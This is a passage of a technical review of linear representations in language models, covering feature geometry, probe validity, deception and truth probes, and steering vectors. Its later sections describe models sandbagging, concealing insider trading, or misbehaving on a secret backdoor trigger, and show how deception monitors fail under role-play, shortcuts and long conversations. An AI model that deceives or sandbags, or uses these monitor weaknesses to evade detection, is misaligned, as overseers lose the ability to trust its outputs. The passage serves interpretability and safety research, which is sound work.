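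Engels and colleagues looked for features that no choice of labels would reduce to single directions. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent features, and dog breeds could be features of which only one is active at a time. A circle is not reducible, because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, depend on each other (when the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0), and rotating the circle doesn't remove that dependence.

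Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Dictionary vectors that point in similar directions may together represent one larger feature, so they grouped the vectors by similarity and examined what each group rebuilt. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these reconstructions formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

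A circle suits calendar arithmetic. Three days after Friday is Monday, and on a circle of seven days, adding three days is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn. On a line numbered from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), Friday plus three is 8, and the model would need an extra step to convert 8 to 1. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered such questions, and concluded that the circle was the unit the models computed with.

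This counts against one-dimensional features but not against linearity in the wider sense. The circle lies in a flat plane, so two directions span it, and rotating it by a fixed angle is a linear operation. Linear probes can also identify each day perfectly. Along the direction for Monday, Monday has a value of 1 and its neighbours have a value of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. But a linear readout can't recover the number of the day from the circle. The best linear fit to the numbers 1 to 7 accounts for only 66% of their variance. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and say that their title refers only to features that need more than one dimension.

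One revision of the usual picture of superposition treats an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The features still add up, but some of them occupy planes instead of lines.

A retest two years later raised doubts about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early hour moved the activation for a day towards the previous day, and a late hour towards the next, as if the arcs between the days stood for times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences combining 22 clock times with the seven days. The shifts occurred but were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%)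 lay outside the plane of the circle.

Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days didn't fill the arcs either, and nor did almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages. Gupta and colleagues also measured the size of the Jacobian from an early layer to a late one at points all around the circle. This size had seven minima, one at each day, so the later layers responded least to small changes near the real weekdays and more strongly in between. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The circular arrangement is real, but the parts of a smooth curve between the seven points are interpolated by whoever draws it.

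### Helices for numbers

A helix combines a circle with a line. For example, a number n on a helix with a period of 10 has the coordinates n, cos(36n°) and sin(36n°), so its position along the line gives its size and its position on the circle gives its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix of this kind. Their interventions gave strong evidence that the helix is involved in addition and subtraction, and showed that it also matters in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

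They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. In the example with a period of 10, the numbers 7 and 8 sit at 252 and 288 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which represents a last digit of 5.

Like the circle, the helix fits in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so it refutes only the claim that a number is one direction. Adding a fixed number is linear because it rotates the circle by a fixed angle. Adding two numbers that both vary is nonlinear because it requires products, as in cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a linear map cannot multiply two of its inputs. A model can therefore store numbers in a form that is easy to recover with linear tools and still compute with them nonlinearly.

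### Onion codes in recurrent networks

The clearest counterexample to the strong form comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained networks of a standard design, the gated recurrent unit, to read a sequence and then repeat it, which requires remembering the order of the tokens. They expected a separate linear subspace for each position. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 hidden units, instead used magnitude to tell the positions apart, in nested layers like those of an onion.

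A code for two tokens, each either plus or minus, shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let a single number store the first token as 1 or −1 and the second as 0.1 or −0.1, and add the two. The four possible sequences give these totals:

| First token | Second token | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | 1.1 |
| + | − | 0.9 |
| − | + | −0.9 |
| − | − | −1.1 |

The second token alternates from row to row, so no single threshold on the stored number separates plus from minus. A decoder has to read the first token, subtract its 1 or −1, and then read the second from what is left.

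In this simplified code, the stored number is still a weighted sum of the two tokens, so it satisfies linear representation as Garg and colleagues define it, but not linear accessibility. Changing the axes would not make the tokens linearly accessible, because both are stored along the same axis. The small networks' code is similar in that any direction cuts across several layers of the onion, so the positions have no linear subspaces of their own. Most causal tests would have missed this code because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, they intervene only on linear subspaces.

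The larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 units, did store each position in its own linear subspace, though their behaviour was also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. This suggests networks use onion-like codes when they are short of dimensions. Nobody has shown that large language models use such a code, but superposition means they are short of dimensions too.

### Curved manifolds

Circles and helices are examples of representation manifolds, curved surfaces on which the activations for related inputs lie. Researchers have reported them for colours, places, dates and degrees of belief. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found that the activations of a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process traced a fractal of probabilities, as theory had predicted. In 2025, Modell and colleagues formally explained how the geometry of such a surface can reflect the structure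 of the concept it represents.

The fact that the surface lies in a flat subspace does not by itself support a linear account, because the whole activation space is flat. Any seven points fit in a flat subspace of six dimensions, so the weekdays would have passed this test whatever their arrangement. The result for the weekday circle is informative only because the circle needs two dimensions rather than six. Calling a curve linear when it winds through dozens of dimensions would tell us little about how a model uses it.

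A manifold can also arise from features that are each one-dimensional. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for early, middle and late in the month, and each feature fades out as the next fades in. As the date advances, the activation moves along a curve from the first direction to the second and then to the third. Three ordinary features would completely explain this curve. Gupta and colleagues cite further reasons for caution, including evidence that such shapes can follow from statistical regularities in the training data and that a model may arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without computing with the circle. Interventions like those of Engels and colleagues are needed to tell whether the model uses the shape.

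### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. An early example from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, shows why. Vector addition on embeddings from a method called GloVe solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one, and neither score is the right one for the method as a whole.

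One proposal is that every claim that a feature is linearly represented should name a model, a layer, the feature and a set of inputs. If h is the layer's activation, the feature is linearly represented in that layer when some matrix W and offset b make Wh + b predict it on those inputs with an average loss below a stated tolerance. This definition covers only the form of the representation. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires an intervention on h that changes the output in the corresponding way.

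In the middle layers of the Othello model, "mine or yours" meets the definition with a tolerance of 5% error, while "black or white" fails on the same games. The vector additions show that the model also uses "mine or yours". For weekdays, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) meets the definition but the day's number from 1 to 7 does not, so the result depends on how one writes down the feature. The dispute over dimensions therefore becomes a choice of target, which the researcher has to state in advance.

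Under this definition, each verdict covers only one combination, so a verdict about one model doesn't carry over to another. The definition also doesn't explain why some combinations pass and others fail, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even this is not specific enough. A displacement, such as a steering vector, is added to an activation, whereas a probe takes an activation and returns a number. Software stores both as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them or substitute one for the other, but they are different mathematical objects and transform differently under a change of coordinates.

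Whether a displacement and a probe point in the same direction can depend on the weights, even among networks that compute the same function. For example, in a layer of two ReLU units, doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the network's function unchanged. A displacement of (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and a probe of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to return the same number. The two vectors were identical before the change, but the cosine of the angle between them is now 0.8.

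Garg and colleagues arrive at the same distinction by studying superposition. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe for "cat" must give zero on the "happy" vector, so it is (1, −1), and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1). Adding the representation vector (1, 0) raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and doesn't change the reading for "happy". Adding the probe (1, −1) raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by 1. A researcher who steers with a probe may therefore change features that the probe was designed not to detect.

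Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state what kind of object they are studying, how they obtained it, which changes of coordinates should not matter, and what they claim about it. They concede that developers run one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about that model. But if other weights could compute the same function with a different geometry, they say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Lee and colleagues' test of whether a representation has formed meets this standard because a different W can undo any invertible change of coordinates. Much of the literature reports angles between directions, which often do not meet it.

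In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a strong form of the hypothesis that features are directions. They suppose that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, with directions distinct enough for a decoder to recover which ones are active. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is essentially the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

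They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for the missing sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better overall.

The theory has to explain why sparse autoencoders of different sizes, or with different random starts, often find different features. Peng and colleagues proved that under their assumptions a small autoencoder should recover the most common atoms and a larger one should add rarer ones. They derived three predictions and tested them using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

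- Many features in a small autoencoder should reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in those with 4,096 features had a match in every larger size, where a match means a cosine of at least 0.7.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that ranks directions by variance.
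- Large autoencoders should recover both general and specific features. Recovery was best at the two largest sizes for word prefixes, places and species. The feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as size first increased and then returned, though this dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more features per text.

Chance can't explain the matches, because the best of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given one. But the predictions are easy to satisfy, because "many" isn't a specific number. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees a number of recovered atoms proportional to the square root of the autoencoder's size. For 4,096 features that is 64 times an unknown constant, so a match rate far below 70% would also have been consistent with the theory. Peng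 and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the intermediate activations of language models, which most of the dispute is about.

Peng and colleagues show that small sets of atomic features can trace out manifolds for dates and colours, so circular representations would not refute the theory. An onion code would refute it, because its tokens share directions and differ only in magnitude, which the assumption of distinct directions rules out.

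## Whether a linear probe finds what the model uses

Lee and colleagues distinguish the form of a representation from its use, but many studies report only how well a probe can read the representation. Linear probes take little compute to train, and researchers have used them to look for grammar, the state of an Othello board and, more recently, lies. A probe's high accuracy might mean that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, or that the probe will work on new kinds of input. Each of these claims needs its own test, and a probe can pass one test and fail the others.

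### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false and records the activation vector h at one layer, often at the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe computes a score

s = w·h + b,

and logistic regression converts this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that it was not trained on.

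Accuracy depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe labels a statement true. Many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but a probe with its threshold at zero would now label every statement false.

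### Whether the information is present

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe can learn a task itself. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could identify each word and memorize its usual tag. Similarly, the nonlinear alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues could carry out an algorithm themselves.

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorize. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang used activations from ELMo, an early language model.

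| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorizing random tags, though even the linear probe learned most of them. Comparing layers by selectivity can also give a different result from comparing them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have scored higher on the first layer only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

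*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks differ too much from language. A part-of-speech tagger has to use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but in the control task "love" always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for any word it did not see in training.

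Researchers can also design a control for a suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

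### Whether the model uses it

A network can encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then probed all the networks for tense on other sentences. For one typical design, the probe was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless and 82.9% when the training data had included all tenses.

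Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier system had learned from large amounts of text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the same comparison gave 63.1% and 63.8%, where chance was 50%. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had networks classify whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect which strings contained a "c", though less accurately in smaller networks. Spare capacity seems to let a network retain information that its task doesn't require.

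One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to remove the directions the probe had used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

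Deleting any direction may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
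| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for parts of speech. Removing that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could easily decode where phrases start, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Grammatical relations seem to matter most, but that test removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones did almost as much harm. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

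Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In the experiments in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT therefore appears to use phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to predict a word from context. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later nonlinear layer might still recover the property from what remains.

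A linear probe can find information that a model fails to use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this and the reverse in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain parts of the last layer, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there.

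Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

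Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller on data they had not used for the rankings, at 12% against 8.5%. The removals didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", which suggests that the shared features carry evidence for answering "True".

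A feature's match with the probe's weights also doesn't show how often the feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both match and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features chosen by match alone. The probe's weights were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, and the probe's actual readings were a better one.

### Two properties that always occur together

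A probe can also detect a different property from the one it was trained to detect. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the answer follows the user's instructions and −3 if it does not. In the training data, every true answer follows the instructions and every false answer breaks them, so every training activation is (1, 3) or (−1, −3).

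Any weights (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give these answers the correct labels, 1 and −1. These weights all fit the training data equally well, but a penalty on large weights can favour some over others. The smallest are (0.1, 0.3), which rely mainly on instruction-following because that coordinate varies more.

| Answer | Activation | Score with weights (0.1, 0.3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
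| True, follows instructions | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| False, breaks instructions | (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 |
| True, breaks instructions | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 1 |
| False, follows instructions | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | −1 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 on new answers that resemble the training data. If the user asks for false answers, only the last two kinds occur, and the first probe's AUROC falls to 0. A control task with random labels would not reveal this failure, because the activations contain both of the properties being confused.

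A removal test on the training data wouldn't help either. Removing the direction (1, 3) turns every training activation into (0, 0), which erases both properties. If the model used only the second coordinate, its behaviour would change, and the researcher might conclude that it had been using truth. Elazar and colleagues partly guard against this by giving the model the correct value of the removed property and retraining its last layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop. But when two properties always occur together, restoring one restores the other, so the researcher needs examples that have one property without the other.

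### Truth and deception probes

In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, across several datasets. Their training data included affirmed and negated statements about the locations of cities and translations from Spanish. They also intervened on the activations and found evidence that the direction representing truth plays a role in the model's behaviour.

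In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to detect deception rather than false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression learns to tell the two cases apart without the last five tokens of the statement, so that it has to rely on the instruction's effect and not on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

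In an early post, Anthropic reported that a probe predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when models trained to misbehave on a secret trigger would do so. The researchers built the probe from pairs of answers to the same question, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

Levinstein and Herrmann raised both practical and conceptual objections to using probes as lie detectors. In one test, probes trained on true and false statements misclassified the negations of those statements. A probe that tracks truth should reverse its answer when "not" is added to a sentence. A probe that instead responds to, say, familiar combinations of words might give the same answer for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because both combine Paris with France. Similarly, deception probes often flag fiction and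 role-play even though nobody is being deceived.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too varied for one probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, statements, layers and ways of combining tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of statements. They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

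| Choice of probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's original instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The original instructions gave an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging with this smaller model, far below the figure for Llama 3.3 70B. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, they gave 0.374, worse than chance. The best matched probe raised this to 0.697.

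The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each matched probe after seeing its results on the dataset. When they instead chose the probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the original probe for 12 of them, but was among the top three for only eight. Several probes designed for different kinds of deception gave nearly the same scores, so a few underlying directions may account for much of what they detect.

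### Removing the shortcuts

When a model plays an actor or a conspiracy theorist, it is harder to say what counts as a lie, because the model may say false things that fit the part. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They collected answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, along with the models' ordinary answers to the same questions.

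In the first version of the test, each answer appeared under the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could score well just by detecting that the model was playing a character. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's instructions. Another test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, the model might have to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe would compare "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes, all linear, on Llama 3.3 70B.

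| What the probe learned from | Answers under their own instructions | Both answers under the character's instructions | Truth against instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
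| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe with no information about truth would score about 0.5. Scores near zero show that a probe reliably separates true from false but with the labels reversed, as in the two-coordinate example. These probes apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

The new training set combined true and false statements with questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. For those questions, the false answer followed the instructions and was much more likely under the model's own predictions, which broke the usual link between truth, obedience and probability. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because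 the training data contained no such characters.

There may be other shortcuts that nobody has looked for. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known shortcuts, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) changed the activations available to a probe but kept its training data the same. They first trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then ran a principal component analysis on the training activations and kept the 100 components with the most variance.

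Next, they used each new dataset's labels to search for the components that helped most on it, but still trained the probe only on role-play. The AUROC rose to 0.93 on the insider-trading reports with 15 components and to 0.83 on sandbagging with 14, close to that of probes trained on those datasets. The original data had therefore contained most of what the probe needed, but also other patterns that did not carry over. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe did no better than using all the activations.

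A monitor's designers usually won't have labels for the situations that worry them most, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from examples and guess which ones would apply elsewhere. Using the 19 most promising components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

### Representations that change during a conversation

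A probe can fail even when the inputs don't come from a different dataset. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the same probe at successive points in one conversation, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with the factual answer "yes" and half with "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of the conversation.

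For each question, they inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer and recorded the activation at that word. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers and held back the rest for testing.

If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability, their margin score is

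margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)].

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall than non-factual ones, and negative when the order has reversed. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If both scores fall by 4, it still adds 3, although a probe with its threshold at zero would now reject both answers. A negative margin therefore can't come from an equal drop across all the scores.

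In a warm-up experiment, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model's answer was that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the instruction, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, as did both probes on another model, Qwen3 14B.

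The probe might have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. To fit both sets, the probe had to use a direction that indicated the facts even when the model had been told to reverse its answers.

They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The retrained probe's margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. Its margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, so the probe now scored the non-factual answers as more factual. The model's own answers had changed in a similar way.

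| Questions | Factual answers with no conversation (%) | On opposite day (%) | After the consciousness conversation (%) | After the chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The factual answer to some questions, such as whether a language model has subjective experiences, is debatable. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and they found the same reversal there.

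Lampinen and colleagues conclude that such shifts reflect role-play and not a lasting change in what the model knows. The margin also reversed when Gemma itself took part in the conversation about consciousness instead of receiving a script. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. After the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the margin partway back.

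The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. The study covers only a few conversations. Since it reads the activations after the answer has appeared, it doesn't show that they cause the answer.

### Whether the linear form or the label failed

Most of these failures come from the training data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of their ten datasets, nine of the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. On those nine datasets, some direction in the activations therefore separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, but the general-purpose probes had found a different one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues even worked on all their tests with a single direction.

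The evidence on long conversations is less clear. Lampinen's retrained probe and von Klinski's new one both learned from questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. Lampinen's still failed on questions about the topic of a long conversation. Von Klinski's worked on characters set up by a one-line instruction, but von Klinski and colleagues did not test longer conversations, in which models can gradually drift into a character. Neither group trained a linear probe on the conversation-specific questions as asked both before and after the conversation, which would show whether one direction could fit both.

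The model may not represent truth in a direction of its own. Suppose its activations record whether an answer fits the current role and, separately, whether that role is truthful about the topic. If each is written as 1 or −1, the truth of the answer is their product. A linear probe can't compute that product, for the same reason it couldn't tell black from white discs in the Othello model. It would work only if the model also had a separate direction for truth. The retrained probe shows that Gemma has such a direction for general science on opposite day, but not that it has one for every topic and role.

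A nonlinear probe could compute the product, but none of these studies compared linear and nonlinear probes on the same shifts. Lampinen and colleagues tried an unsupervised method for finding a truth direction, but that method is also linear. It usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and after a long conversation it was unreliable even on generic questions. Yoo and Skapars leave open whether their results extend to nonlinear probes.

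A more flexible probe would have the same problem when two properties always occur together. In the example with two coordinates, a nonlinear probe could also fit the training data perfectly by reading only instruction-following. It would have more ways to be wrong on other inputs, and Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that it would also memorize more. Examples that have one property without the other would help either kind of probe.

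### Probes as monitors

Probes appeal to developers because the model has already computed the activations, so a monitor needs little more than a weighted sum. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues of probes for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. The best probes performed about as well as language models fine-tuned as monitors, with as little as a millionth of the computation. This makes it practical to check every response with a probe and send only the suspicious ones to a slower monitor or a person.

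If serious deception is rare, most alarms from a monitor used this way may be false. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million responses, it will flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The probe's AUROC could be well above 0.95, yet fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If a new kind of input shifts all the scores upwards, the number of false alarms can grow sharply with no change in the AUROC.

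Natarajan and colleagues advise that organizations deploying probes decide which kinds of deception they most need to catch, train probes for those, and test them in matching situations. They also recommend combining probes with other safeguards and rechecking them as conditions change. Lampinen's results are also a reason to test probes at different points in long conversations, and on the topic under discussion. After 20 messages, a probe that is still accurate on general science questions may already give reversed results on the conversation's main subject.

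## Whether a push along a direction has a proportional effect

A probe reads a model's activations along a direction, and steering changes them. The Othello experiments did both, and adding a "mine" or "yours" direction changed the moves the model predicted. If the effect of such a push is proportional to its size, researchers can use one direction to measure, strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and they can use a derivative to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's activations.

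### What a steering vector should do

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In contrastive activation addition, a method that Nina Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, it is a difference of means. Suppose a researcher wants a model to prefer small immediate rewards. One training question offers 100 dollars in a week as answer A and 10 dollars now as answer B. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by "B", runs it again on the question followed by "A", and records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the answers that do and do not show the behaviour, the steering vector over N questions is

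s = [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + … + (a_N⁺ − a_N⁻)]/N.

To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to the activation a while the model generates its answer. The number λ is the dose, and a negative dose should weaken the behaviour. A common measure of the effect is m, the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour against the one that does not. Raising m by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

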